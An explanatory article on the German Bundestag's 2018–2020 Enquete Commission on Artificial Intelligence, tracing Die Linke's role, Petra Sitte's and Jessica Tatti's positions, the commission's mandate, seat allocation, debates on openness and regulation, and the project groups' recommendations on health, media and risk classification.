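# Petra Sitte, Die Linke and the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence

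## The 2018 motion and what it asked the commission to do

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. From September 2018 to October 2020, 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the economy, the state and working life, and recommended how lawmakers should respond. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) sponsored the motion that created it, together with two opposition groups, the liberal FDP and Die Linke (the Left). The Greens and the right-wing AfD, also in opposition, did not sign. Two years later, Die Linke abstained on the commission's final report.

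Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti spoke for the Left in the founding debate. Sitte, an economist, sat in the Bundestag from 2005 to 2025 and worked mainly on research and digital policy. She was the Left's rapporteur for technology assessment in the 2009 to 2013 term. *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (Sitte, Achelwilm and colleagues, October 2018) contains the Left's written questions about the government's AI strategy.

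### What an Enquete Commission is

The Bundestag introduced Enquete Commissions in 1969. According to *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of the parliament's data handbook, their purpose is to prepare decisions on broad and difficult matters together with outside experts. These experts are members of the commission, whereas in an ordinary committee they only give evidence. A Bundestag brochure describes their equal standing with the members of parliament as the special feature of the format.

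Rule 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure lets a majority set up an Enquete commission and requires the Bundestag to set one up if a quarter of its members demand it. The motion must state the commission's mandate. The parliamentary groups are supposed to agree on the members, whom the president of the Bundestag then appoints. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its size. The commission must report early enough for the Bundestag to debate its findings before the electoral term ends.

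The rule guarantees little beyond that debate. An Enquete Commission cannot pass laws, and neither the parliament nor the government has to act on its advice. Members knew this when they debated the AI commission in 2018. Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, said that experts from the commission on "Internet and Digital Society", which had ended five years earlier, were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to a political decision (Bundestag, 2018).

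The federal government was also gathering advice at the time. Under the coalition agreement, its Data Ethics Commission was to propose ethical guidelines and a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms and AI. The government set the guiding questions itself, as it explained in Bundestag printed paper 19/5678. The Digital Council, a small group of outside advisers, also worked for the government. Opposition parties had no right to name members of either body or to shape what it studied. They had both rights in an Enquete Commission, at least to some degree, which partly explains why an opposition party might want its name on the founding motion.

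### From the May decision to the June motion

The coalition proposed the commission. On 7 and 8 May 2018, the executive boards of its parliamentary groups resolved to introduce a motion in June and pass it before the summer recess. The text of their decision, the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), lists only CDU/CSU and SPD as sponsors. The proposed title referred to "societal responsibility and economic potential".

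Eleven questions followed, many of them about competitiveness. The boards wanted to know what economic conditions Germany and the European Union needed to take the lead in AI innovation, how research results could reach the market faster, and how to create a climate that favoured start-ups. They asked for a balanced debate in the opening question, but one that emphasised the opportunities. Even the question on ethical principles included a part about how ethics might lead to more value creation.

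The draft also included questions that were not purely economic. One was about the world of work, including how AI would affect collective wage agreements and co-determination, German employees' legal right to a say in how their company is run. Another was what AI could do for "economic, social and sustainable progress". Both were in the coalition's text before either the Left or the FDP became a sponsor.

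The motion, printed paper 19/2978, is dated 26 June 2018. By then it had four sponsors, and the second half of its title had become "economic, social and ecological potential". The added word "social" translates *sozial*, which has overtones of fairness and the welfare state. The original title already included *gesellschaftlich* ("societal"), which means "concerning society as a whole".

It is hard to tell exactly when the title changed. On 26 June itself, the chairman of the CDU/CSU group, Volker Kauder (2018), in *Bericht des Vorsitzenden*, still announced the commission to his colleagues under the short title. The two words may have been added at the last moment. Kauder may equally have used the short title out of habit, since three months later the press release of the SPD-Fraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), had the long title at the top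 and the short one in its opening sentence.

The best evidence suggests that the Greens, who did not sign the motion, asked for the change. Anna Christmann told the Bundestag that her Green group would vote for the motion because, after good talks across the groups, it gave the commission a truly comprehensive mandate. She said the mandate "now" covered economic, social and ecological opportunities and risks. Her colleague Dieter Janecek was more direct. After speaking about using AI to make production greener and to steer traffic, he thanked the coalition and the other groups for taking up "the green ideas in this context".

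Neither Sitte nor Tatti made a comparable claim for the Left. Sitte welcomed one item in the motion, the question of how people should deal with machines with human-like properties, but did not take credit for it. No known document from the talks links a particular word or question to the Left. The Greens very probably had some part in adding "ecological". "Social" could have come from the Left, but the SPD had as good a reason to want it, Christmann praised it too, and the idea was in the coalition's own draft in May.

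### The mandate

The sponsors asked the commission to examine the opportunities and problems that AI brings, and then to say what the state should do about them. Green members quoted the second task in 2020, in questions printed with the government's reply in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). The commission was to use its findings to identify where the state needed to act at national, European and international level, and to draw up "concrete proposals" for political decision-makers. The German phrase for those proposals matches the May decision word for word, so the four sponsors seem to have built on the coalition's draft.

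The May questions and the June speeches suggest that members took "societal responsibility" in the title to cover ethics and law. The issues included whether there are areas of life where using AI is indefensible or where ethics requires it, by whose values machines decide when they are faster than people, and who ensures that the decisions are lawful. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who later chaired the commission, gave the Bundestag two examples. On autonomous weapons, she asked whether there are points at which a human being must still make the decision. She also described software that helps judges in Pennsylvania decide on early release from prison by estimating the risk of reoffending, and said that skin colour weighed heavily in the estimate.

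"Economic potential" covered the questions on innovation, research and business already mentioned, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. The "social" part was mainly about work and who gains from the technology. Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD group, opened the debate by calling for a fair distribution of the wealth that machines produce, and the minutes record applause from Sitte at that point. Ecology had the least basis in the May draft, where only the word "sustainable" in one question referred to it. It still featured in the commission's work. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled a digest of the final report for trade unionists, list AI's potential for ecological sustainability among the report's cross-cutting themes.

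The AI commission had 38 members, which was large by the standard of rule 56. The rule normally limits outside members to nine and provides for one member of parliament per group unless the Bundestag decides otherwise. With six groups, that comes to at most 15 members.

The commission's size also affected the balance of power. With one seat per group, the coalition would have held two of the six parliamentary seats and the Left one. Splitting the AI commission's 19 parliamentary seats by the groups' strength gives the coalition eleven, a majority, and the Left two. The Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), a second motion of 26 June with the same four sponsors, created a commission on vocational training that also had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Its parliamentary seats were divided in the same way, with the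 CDU/CSU naming seven members, the SPD four, and each of the other groups two.

The AI commission was to deliver its report after the summer recess of 2020, about two years after its first meeting on 27 September 2018. This was earlier than necessary. The rules required only that a report arrive in time for a debate before the 2021 election, and the vocational training commission had until the end of the term. The government adopted its own AI strategy in November 2018 without waiting for the report, barely two months after the commission first met. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU had told the Bundestag in June that this would do no harm, because the commission could draw on the results.

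### Signatures, seats and the vote

Whether the motion needed the Left's signature can be worked out from the number of seats. In June 2018 the Bundestag had 709 members, two of whom belonged to no group.

| Parliamentary group | Seats | Sponsor of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 246 | yes |
| SPD | 153 | yes |
| AfD | 92 | no |
| FDP | 80 | yes |
| The Left | 69 | yes |
| Greens | 67 | no |

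A quarter of the house was 178 members, and the CDU/CSU alone had more than that. The coalition partners together held 399 seats, a comfortable majority, so they could have founded the commission without opposition votes, on the terms they had written down in May.

The government parties wanted the commission, so nobody had to use the quarter rule. Had they opposed it, the Left's 69 seats would have mattered more, because no two opposition groups together had the 178 seats needed to force a commission. The AfD and the FDP, the two largest, had 172. The FDP and the Greens had 147, or 216 with the Left.

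The extra signatures gave the coalition's motion broader support. Kolbe said in the debate that she liked Enquete Commissions because they work towards a consensus in society and try to cooperate across group lines. Sponsorship by the governing parties alone would have made it harder to achieve either, especially because the groups were supposed to agree on the experts. The SPD emphasized the wider backing on the day of the vote. In the SPD-Fraktion's press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), Bartol spoke of a joint decision by the four groups.

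By co-sponsoring the motion, the Left publicly endorsed the commission's mandate. This brought it no additional seats, because seats were allocated by the size of each parliamentary group, and the Greens and the AfD received theirs without signing. A group could also influence the text without signing, as the Greens' thanks for the talks show. Staying off the list of sponsors also left the Greens free to propose an amendment on public meetings.

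The party had been treated worse before. In 1995 the PDS, from which the Left later emerged, proposed an Enquete Commission on "democratic and social answers" to the new information technologies. According to the Bundestag handbook, the house rejected that motion but adopted those of the SPD and of the CDU/CSU and FDP on the same subject. In the same year four other parties, from the CDU/CSU to the Greens, jointly sponsored commissions on sustainable development and on demographic change, and the PDS could only table amendments, which failed. In 2018 the Left was among the sponsors. The printed paper on vocational training lists the group leaders, with Kauder at the top and Sahra Wagenknecht and Dietmar Bartsch of the Left at the bottom. Since there were two such motions on one day, the Left's signature under the AI motion looks more like part of a general arrangement about Enquete Commissions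 than the result of a special bargain over AI.

Members disputed on the floor whether the AfD had received the same offer. Marc Jongen welcomed the commission on the AfD's behalf but regretted that nobody had asked his group to co-sign. He passed on a rumour from the corridors that Chancellor Angela Merkel had forbidden it. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU called out that this was false, and Bartol called out that everyone had received the text. Schipanski, the next speaker, said that the sponsors had asked all the groups and that the AfD had declined, for reasons he could not explain. Neither side produced a document. Schipanski's account has more support because members of both coalition parties contradicted Jongen on the spot, though all of them had an interest in doing so.

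AfD members disagreed about the commission. Uwe Kamann, the party's first speaker, said he was grateful for it, while Martin Hebner, also of the AfD, heckled that the coalition was far too late and that the whole exercise was occupational therapy. The Bundestag adopted the motion on 28 June 2018 with the support of all six groups.

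## What Sitte and the Left wanted, and where the other parties differed

The unanimous vote of 28 June 2018 followed an hour of debate in which speakers, even within the Left, expected different things of the new commission. Petra Sitte, who spoke first for the group, was mostly interested in the technology and the rules for it, while Jessica Tatti was mostly interested in who owns it and who pays for the change.

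### Sitte's speech

Sitte began by saying that people had used the term "artificial intelligence" in its present sense for 60 years, so one might think the Bundestag was a little late. She still found the debate highly topical because of progress in machine learning, which she called the "more correct" name, according to the Bundestag minutes. In machine learning, software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Her first concern, which follows from this method, was how people should deal with systems whose decision logic they could no longer readily follow. She expected better pattern recognition to bring autonomous software into fields where until then only people had acted, such as road traffic, personal communication and the law.

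She then sorted the commission's questions by urgency. Some needed quick answers, because the technology was already in use or because the law was shaping its development. Her example was text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or data, on which machine learning relies. It usually requires copying the works first, so copyright law can restrict it. The EU was reforming that law at the time, and Sitte warned the CDU/CSU in particular that the reform would bring restrictions with consequences for AI.

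Sitte agreed with Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU that the more fundamental questions were a matter for society as a whole. One of these was the motion's question about machines with human-like properties, which people had until recently thought impossible. She hoped the commission would address a wide range of questions, from the conditions for current technology to those that concern civilisation and, finally, who actually dominates whom.

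This question is the closest either Left speaker came to what people now discuss as AI risk. The context suggests that Sitte meant control between machines and people. She had just been speaking of human-like machines, and she added that the matter belonged in an Enquete Commission "already today", as if it still lay in the future. But "who" and "whom" could also stand for companies and their users, which was Tatti's subject. Sitte did not describe how machines might gain control, or say when this might happen or how likely it was. Her question is good evidence that she wanted parliament to discuss control over advanced machines in 2018, but no evidence that she expected people to lose that control.

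She was not alone in raising such things. René Röspel of the SPD cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU pointed out that, in the same quotation, Hawking said it might also be the best. Dieter Janecek of the Greens thought anything like "Terminator" was still a long way off.

Sitte closed by saying it would be a great pity if the public took note of the results with interest and they then disappeared into drawers without any influence on policy. Mario Mieruch's complaint about the earlier internet commission, which sat from 2010 to 2013, gave her worry some support, but he overstated his case. In the foreword to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), the chairman, Axel E. Fischer, counted the call for a permanent committee on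 the subject among the most important results. By 2018 the Bundestag had a committee on the "Digital Agenda", which was to take the lead in following the AI commission's work. Still, a parliament can set up a committee more easily than it can change the law, and one committee is a modest result for three years of work and twelve interim reports.

The Left's group took part in the internet commission and co-wrote two additions to the final report's chapter on online participation. It is unclear whether Sitte herself was a member, and she did not mention it in the debate.

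### Tatti's speech

Tatti began by congratulating a Leipzig team that had just won a world title with its robots, the day after Germany's men went out of the football World Cup. Five of the six groups applauded. She said Germany ranked nearer the bottom in digital infrastructure. She cited the European Court of Auditors, which thought the 2025 broadband targets were probably out of reach, and said there was no point in talking about self-driving cars without proper networks.

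Her main theme was the market power of large technology firms. Like Sitte, she attacked the EU copyright reform, but on different grounds. She argued that the reform's champion in Brussels, the CDU politician Axel Voss, would strengthen the monopolies of Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, because large platforms could afford to develop upload filters, software that checks users' posts for copyrighted material, while the operator of a small forum hardly could. She saw the same firms leading in AI, and said that anyone who wanted transparent systems and did not want to leave the technology to Facebook, Alibaba, Google and Amazon had to set a legal framework for it.

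Sitte then turned to work and welfare. She argued that employees needed effective retraining to have secure jobs in the future, and that small and medium-sized firms, non-commercial providers and open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use and change, needed protection and support. She considered a strong welfare state indispensable in a time of upheaval. The commission therefore had to question "neoliberal" patterns of thought, she argued, so that digital change would serve employees, private users and society as a whole, and not only large corporations.

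Sitte and Tatti both called for rules and criticised the copyright reform, but otherwise their speeches could almost have come from different parties. Sitte did not mention wages, jobs, the welfare state or any company, and Tatti did not mention machines with human-like properties. SPD members joined the applause three times during or after Sitte's speech, while only Tatti's own group applauded her once she had moved on from football. Sitte described a task that most of the house could accept, whereas Tatti's speech was closer to a party programme and contained more definite demands.

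### What the other groups wanted

Like the Left, the SPD, a governing party, wanted the gains from AI to be shared fairly. Sören Bartol wanted Europe to lead in innovation and to spread the resulting wealth through education, industrial policy and "intelligent" tax law. Daniela Kolbe asked how technical progress could become social progress, and whether people in care have a right to the touch of another human being.

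Röspel went further: he expected self-driving vehicles and other applications to cost jobs, and he did not want politicians to simply accept whatever happened. Given the position of Google, Apple and Amazon, he said, society might have to discuss whether a social market economy could distribute the benefits of AI fairly, or whether another model was needed, such as a social contract built around the common good. This suggestion was at least as radical as Tatti's remark about neoliberal thinking, even though Röspel belonged to the coalition. He doubted, however, that the commission could settle the standing of human beings in relation to AI in two years.

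The CDU/CSU argued that those who only buy a technology have little say in its values. Schön said China was investing heavily while giving little weight to privacy and individual dignity. If Germans wanted AI that respected both, they had to develop it themselves and bring it to market. Andreas Steier, who had worked for 20 years in Luxembourg, including on driver assistance systems, added that the United States had the consumer data and China a different data ethic, so Germany should compete on quality and safety. The party also addressed the Left's subjects when Durz asked what AI would mean for the welfare state and whether it would raise new questions of distribution.

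Martin Hebner of the AfD challenged Schön on the timetable, asking what she still wanted to define by 2020 when companies were already using AI. She replied that politicians should not tell individual firms how to organise their work, but had to set conditions that let them use opportunities and limit risks.

The FDP's Mario Brandenburg, a former software developer, emphasised that people stood to gain better diagnoses, fewer road deaths and faster public administration. He said that Canada, Japan, Finland and others already had national strategies, while Germans seemed to have stopped dreaming. He wanted algorithms to assist people rather than replace them.

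The Greens also wanted a European path between the United States and China, but Anna Christmann was particularly concerned with public participation. She also warned that the commission must not become a cover for delay. The government had announced an AI centre with France, but she had not yet seen a plan or a budget for it.

The AfD wanted above all for Germany to catch up with the United States and China. Uwe Kamann called for an economic initiative to achieve this and saw Germany's best chance in machine-building. In a profile in *Wenn Maschinen denken*, an issue of the Bundestag's weekly newspaper Das Parlament, he said that AI needed to be given trust in advance. He also wanted a large increase in the research ministry's spending on AI research, which was then roughly 60 million euros. In his speech, he also rejected state surveillance on the model of China's social credit system. His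 colleague Marc Jongen asked what would remain of the free citizen if algorithms made the decisions on which people's lives depend.

### Open or closed meetings

The Greens wanted participation and proposed an amendment, printed paper 19/3016, that would have made all of the commission's meetings public. Christmann argued that politicians had to inform and involve people if AI policy was to centre on them. She said that acceptance of the technology depended on trust, and that trust required a broad debate, which the AI industry's own association was also demanding. Janecek pointed to France, where more than 200 local events had accompanied the work on the national strategy.

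The Left voted for the amendment, as did the AfD and one member of the FDP. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD, which had sponsored the main motion with the Left, had a large majority and voted the amendment down, as Das Parlament reported. Neither Left speaker explained the group's vote, but Left members applauded when Christmann criticised meetings behind closed doors. Sitte also applauded Christmann's call for a debate across society, which was close to what Sitte had just said herself.

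No one on the floor defended closed meetings, but Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist whom the FDP had named as an expert member, did so in a panel discussion the day after the commission's first meeting. Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, transcribe the discussion. Burchardt said members sometimes had to talk a matter through before going public, because a politician might have to admit something or a scientist might want to speak without the boss watching on television. He could imagine opening one meeting in every few to the public, and remarked that outsiders do not sit in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing either. The computer scientist Constanze Kurz, who chaired the panel and had served on the internet commission, was not persuaded that parliament should take a company as its model.

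The internet commission had already broadcast all 20 of its meetings, live or with a delay, although Bundestag committees normally meet in private. Its members had the same argument about openness. Some thought transparency would build trust in politics. Others replied that voters had already given their representatives that trust, and that the demand for ever more transparency expressed exaggerated suspicion. There was also a fear that members would stage fights for the cameras and hold the real discussion elsewhere.

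According to the Bundestag's final report on its internet commission, open meetings mostly did not ruin the discussion as critics had feared. Members got used to the cameras and worked with concentration in front of them, though some found the closed project groups more constructive. The open meetings also did not bring about the broad debate that the Greens hoped for. Fewer people than expected used the blogs and forums, and the commission's Twitter account had just under 7,000 followers. These findings are the commission's judgement of itself. Burchardt's point is stronger for the small groups, where the commission did most of its detailed work and where its members disagreed about cameras.

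The AI commission held some sessions in public and others in private. Its first meeting was public and was broadcast on parliamentary television. Burchardt reported that the Greens were still pressing for all meetings to be open and that other parties were partly divided, but he thought nobody opposed openness in principle. The agenda in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 11. Sitzung* lists a public talk by Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg on justice and non-discrimination, followed by a closed session for questions and discussion. The meeting was then public for about 35 minutes, for four short talks on data, before closing again. The public could therefore hear the experts but not how members of parliament responded. A retreat in November 2019 was entirely closed, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2019).

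### Early law or late law

Brandenburg did not want to regulate in advance. He proposed "regulatory sandboxes", controlled test environments with light rules, where researchers could experiment before lawmakers decided whether to intervene. He said that if lawmakers had rushed to intervene after the first accident with Carl Benz's new vehicle, people might still be riding to hospital by horse. This is a serious argument, because a legislature that acts before it knows the harms may forbid the wrong things. But Brandenburg also wanted parliament to define ethical limits in good time, since otherwise the large technology companies would write their own. He did not explain how such limits would bind anyone without a law.

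Bartol had used the car for the opposite purpose, arguing that AI needs guard rails just as every driver in Germany has to obey rules. Kolbe thought this was perhaps the last moment to choose a direction before society began to slide, as if on a slope. Tatti wanted to act early because, without a legal framework, the firms that already dominated the market would decide what AI looked like. In a motion published that November, the Greens called a consistent legal framework a precondition for the lasting use of AI, not a brake on it (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018).

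Sitte wanted lawmakers to act quickly where technology was already in use but to take their time over the larger questions, so she was not fully on either side. Her one concrete example was text and data mining, where she wanted them to loosen copyright law quickly so that it would not hold back machine learning. The FDP could have shared that aim.

The parties' motions on the government's AI strategy came to a vote in the research committee in December 2018. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), for which Sitte was one of the rapporteurs, gives the results:

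| Motion by | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | AfD | CDU/CSU, SPD, the Left, Greens | FDP |
| FDP | FDP | CDU/CSU, SPD, the Left | AfD, Greens |
| Greens | the Left, Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP |

The FDP's motion included state-funded laboratories where smaller firms could experiment with AI under few regulations. It also made twelve other demands, so the Left's vote against it is only weak evidence of what the group thought of test environments. The FDP liked much of the Greens' motion but abstained because it gave the state too large a role. The Left's support for the Greens' motion was inconsistent, as it voted against it in the interior committee and abstained in the defence committee.

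One item in the AfD's motion would have addressed Sitte's worry that the commission's work would end up in a drawer. It would have obliged the government to take the commission's ongoing work into account when carrying out its strategy. The Left voted against the motion as a whole.

### The questions of October 2018

Sitte took her subjects directly to the government. On 1 October 2018, four days after the commission's first meeting, she and twelve colleagues, including Tatti, submitted 29 written questions about the government's coming AI strategy.

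On text and data mining, Sitte and colleagues asked when the government would keep its promise to make the practice easier for both commercial and non-commercial users. German copyright law had a special rule for it that covered only non-commercial scientific research. They asked whether the government agreed that the restriction to non-commercial use would have to go, and whether it would also review the limit to research. In its reply, the government left both points open and made the timetable depend on the EU negotiations. It added that in May 2018 Germany had been among the member states that introduced a clause into the EU Council's draft allowing each country to permit commercial mining. Sitte had not mentioned this in her speech. The reform therefore let governments avoid the restrictions she feared, but did not require them to.

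Sitte and her colleagues also asked how many people the management consultancy Roland Berger had working on the strategy, at what cost and with what tasks, and whether private contractors would help to carry out and evaluate it. On Roland Berger, the government referred only to its answer to an earlier question from Sitte. It said that no other private contractors were involved and that it was still discussing implementation and evaluation. It also confirmed that the EU's expert group on AI had played no part in preparing the strategy.

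Five questions dealt with technical standards, which can spell out what a law states only in general terms. The government considered ethical rules for autonomous machines and vehicles the most relevant field. It said it had no influence on what standards cost or who could obtain them, because the German standards institute DIN is a private organisation. On open data, Sitte's group asked whether the government would reconsider exempting research data from the duty to publish official data. The government pointed to an evaluation that the law already required.

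The 29 questions reflect many of Sitte's interests and few of Tatti's. One was about a think tank on digital work in the labour ministry, but none was about monopolies, the welfare state or machines dominating people. Asked how it defined AI, the government replied that it was concerned with "weak" AI, systems that solve particular practical problems. More surprisingly, given Sitte's fear that the commission's findings would be filed away, none of the questions was about what the government would do with them, although several were about the role of the government's own advisory bodies.

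The questions on military use were new. Neither Left speaker had mentioned weapons in June, though Kolbe and Brandenburg both had. Sitte and her colleagues asked whether the strategy would cover the military use of AI, and why the government's July outline did not mention it. The government gave no reason for the omission. It said the defence ministry had contributed to the outline and was studying AI so that it could judge possible applications, but had no separate AI strategy. The armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub was not working on AI.

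It was just as uncertain whether the commission would deal with the subject. When Kurz asked about this at the panel, Burchardt could imagine the commission taking it up, but also dropping it. His own institute, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, had resolved not to do research for warfare. He thought some position on the threat was still necessary, because others were developing such weapons.

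## The Left's members and the six project groups

When Aljoscha Burchardt spoke about the commission in September 2018, its members had not yet decided how to divide up their subject. They had first met the day before, in the presence of the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, as the SPD-Fraktion reported, and had done little more than introduce themselves. In the discussion that Burchardt and colleagues transcribe, he said that one spokesperson from each party would meet to set the rough direction, the full commission would then convene, and smaller groups would do the detailed work. Members were to discuss these groups at a retreat in mid-October, and still had to negotiate whether to organise them by ministry, technology or area of use.

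The commission formed six project groups, each covering an area in which AI is used. The groups on the economy, the state and health worked from February to September 2019, and those on work, mobility and the media from October 2019 to July 2020. The full commission kept the topics that affected all six, such as data, law and sustainability. Each group wrote a report for inclusion in the final report and published a short summary of its provisional results. The first three summaries are dated 18 December 2019. The other three are dated 7 September 2020 but, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), came out only on 25 September, about a month before the commission finished.

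In written questions published by the Bundestag, Green members of parliament urged the government to work the December recommendations into its AI strategy immediately, without waiting for the final report.

The summaries give the position of the majority in each group. Members had to save dissenting opinions for the final report. The summaries also do not attribute proposals to individual members, so a recommendation from a group with a Left member is not necessarily the Left's.

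### Who represented the Left

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists The Left's places in the six groups on 12 June 2020 as follows.

| Project group | Chair | Left member | Left deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| State | Anke Domscheit-Berg (the Left) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Katharina Zweig |
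| Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
| Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Each parliamentary group chaired one project group, so Domscheit-Berg's post seems to reflect an even division of the chairs rather than special influence. Not counting deputies, each project group had 13 members: five from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, two from the AfD and one each from the FDP, the Left and the Greens. The coalition outnumbered the opposition eight to five in every project group, including the one Domscheit-Berg chaired.

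A place in a project group did not require a full seat on the commission. The CDU/CSU had seven parliamentary seats, but 11 of its members of parliament are on the list as full members of project groups. The Left had two seats and three members of parliament who were full members of project groups. The weekly newspaper Jungle World describes Sitte as a full member of the commission, so she held one of the seats. The other must have belonged to Tatti or Domscheit-Berg, but the list does not show which, because it marks deputy members only within the project groups.

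Zweig and Butollo were almost certainly full members of the commission, even though both were deputies in their project groups. The list contains 19 people from outside parliament, the same as the number of expert seats, and Zweig and Butollo are the only two in the Left's rows. The Left made a member of parliament its full member in all six groups. In four of them, the FDP had an expert as its full member and a politician as the deputy.

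Zweig is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern. She and her team at the Algorithm Accountability Lab critically examine how people use algorithms, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). Butollo is a sociologist who studies how digital technology changes industrial work and global production. Neither had to speak for the party, because experts are formally independent of the group that names them, as Constanze Kurz pointed out. Burchardt said he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist.

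### Sorting systems by risk

On 10 February 2020, Zweig was the first of five speakers, and the only commission member among them, at a commission meeting on classification, bias, a risk-class model and the control of algorithms. The others came from Z-inspection, an initiative for assessing AI systems; the industry association Bitkom; the campaign group AlgorithmWatch; and the federation of German consumer organisations, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 18. Sitzung* (2020).

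A risk-class model matches the checks on an algorithmic system to the harm it could do where people use it. In her research, Zweig classifies a system by how much damage its mistakes could do to individuals and society, and by how easily the people affected can avoid it or challenge its decisions. Systems that could do more damage and are harder to avoid or challenge belong in higher classes, where operators have to disclose more and let others inspect more.

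An online bookshop's machine learning system for recommending novels, for example, belongs in the lowest class. If it guesses wrong, the damage is trivial, and the customer can easily scroll past the book or go to another shop. Nobody needs to inspect the system in advance, and investigating any complaints is enough.

An employer might use the same technique to rank job applicants. The software learns from past hiring decisions, and if managers favoured men, it may rate women lower. A rejected applicant loses a chance of a job and has little basis for an objection because she does not see the ranking. If many employers buy the same product, she may meet the same error wherever she applies. This system belongs in a high class, so its operator might have to tell applicants how it works, let independent experts test it for discrimination and leave the decision to a person.

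The method is the same in both cases, so a law on machine learning itself would be too strict for the bookshop or too lax for the employer. The model may also help resolve the June 2018 quarrel over early and late regulation, since lawmakers can leave harmless uses alone and still act early on dangerous ones. But someone has to assign each use to a risk class, and companies have a reason to argue for a low one. A scale that measures only risk also leaves out what people lose if a useful system is never introduced.

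The government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed a scheme of this kind in October 2019, with five levels ranging from no special rules to a ban. The project group on work thought companies could use a similar model as a guide when deciding on AI systems, and wanted to add a way of examining the benefits for the various people in a company. Zweig put the idea before the commission, but according to a footnote in the Bundestag's summary of the group's results, members disagreed about classifying AI by risk, both in this group and in the commission as a whole.

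### Domscheit-Berg, the state and mobility

Domscheit-Berg, who chaired the State group, had long campaigned for open government and open data. Her deputy, Zweig, also represented the Left and had also made transparency her subject. The group dealt with public administration, security and infrastructure, and published its first recommendations in December 2019. Because its title included "security", it was the obvious place for the questions about military AI that the Left had put to the government in October 2018.

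As chair, Domscheit-Berg could organise the discussion, but she could not secure a result against the coalition's eight members. They included Saskia Esken, who became co-leader of the SPD in December 2019.

AI in public offices also came up in the project group on work, where Tatti was the Left's member. The group wanted a framework to help officials recognise critical uses of AI and check them properly. It also wanted offices to use any staff time that AI saved to strengthen understaffed departments and give people better advice, mainly to improve quality rather than cut staff.

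Domscheit-Berg's second group, on mobility, also covered energy, logistics and the environment. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) describes law, ethics and the handling of data as an essential part of the group's debates, which ended in joint recommendations.

### Sitte on health and the media

Sitte's first group studied uses of AI such as finding cancer in medical images, recognising early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech and detecting blood poisoning sooner in intensive care. It invited outside specialists, including the medical research association TMF in May 2019. The group's ten recommendations appear in the Bundestag's *PG 3 Projektgruppenbericht*.

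The group wanted investment in hospital IT to rise to the international level, which it put at four per cent. University hospitals estimated that each needed another five to ten million euros a year for IT. The group also wanted patients to be able to choose whether to release their data for research and how much, and to withdraw their consent later. Decentralised trust centres would remove or replace the details that identify a patient before passing the data to a national register, or a network of registers, for researchers to use.

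On nursing care, the group said that the quality of care, not pressure to cut costs, must decide whether a machine takes over a task. It did not want AI to replace nurses, or high prices to keep anyone from using it. These principles suited the Left and the SPD equally well. Daniela Kolbe, who had brought up nursing care in the founding debate, was also a member of the group.

The last recommendation gave patients a right to decide against AI, provided that their refusal did not cause disproportionate extra costs for the health system or disadvantages for other patients. The condition is reasonable in a system that everyone pays into, but it makes the right weakest where it would matter most. If AI becomes the standard method and treatment without it is rare and more expensive, an insurer can argue that the patient's choice costs too much.

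The media group, Sitte's second, dealt with several matters that the Left had raised in 2018, including upload filters. The EU had since adopted its copyright reform, and Article 17 obliged platforms to act against unlicensed uploads. The Bundestag's *PG 6 Projektgruppenbericht* described matching an upload to a known film or song as a largely solved problem, even after someone has mirrored it or added noise. Filters still could not reliably decide whether an upload broke the law, because that depends on context and on existing licences. The group therefore strongly advised against using AI filters routinely without human control.

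This is the clearest overlap between a speech by the Left and the findings of a project group, though their reasons differed. Tatti had been concerned about the power of the large platforms, while the group was worried about freedom of expression and information. The group discussed market power separately, and favoured changes to competition law and possibly a digital tax to keep the media diverse.

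The group also wanted journalists, researchers and market regulators to have access to data held by the large platforms, which it needed itself. It had asked experts from universities, security agencies and civil society whether automated accounts could sway political debate, received very different answers, and concluded that the available data were not enough to prove a threat. No one had systematically analysed whether social media create "filter bubbles" in Germany and Europe, either. Despite these gaps, the group advised a binding limit on the personal data that campaigns may use to target political advertising.

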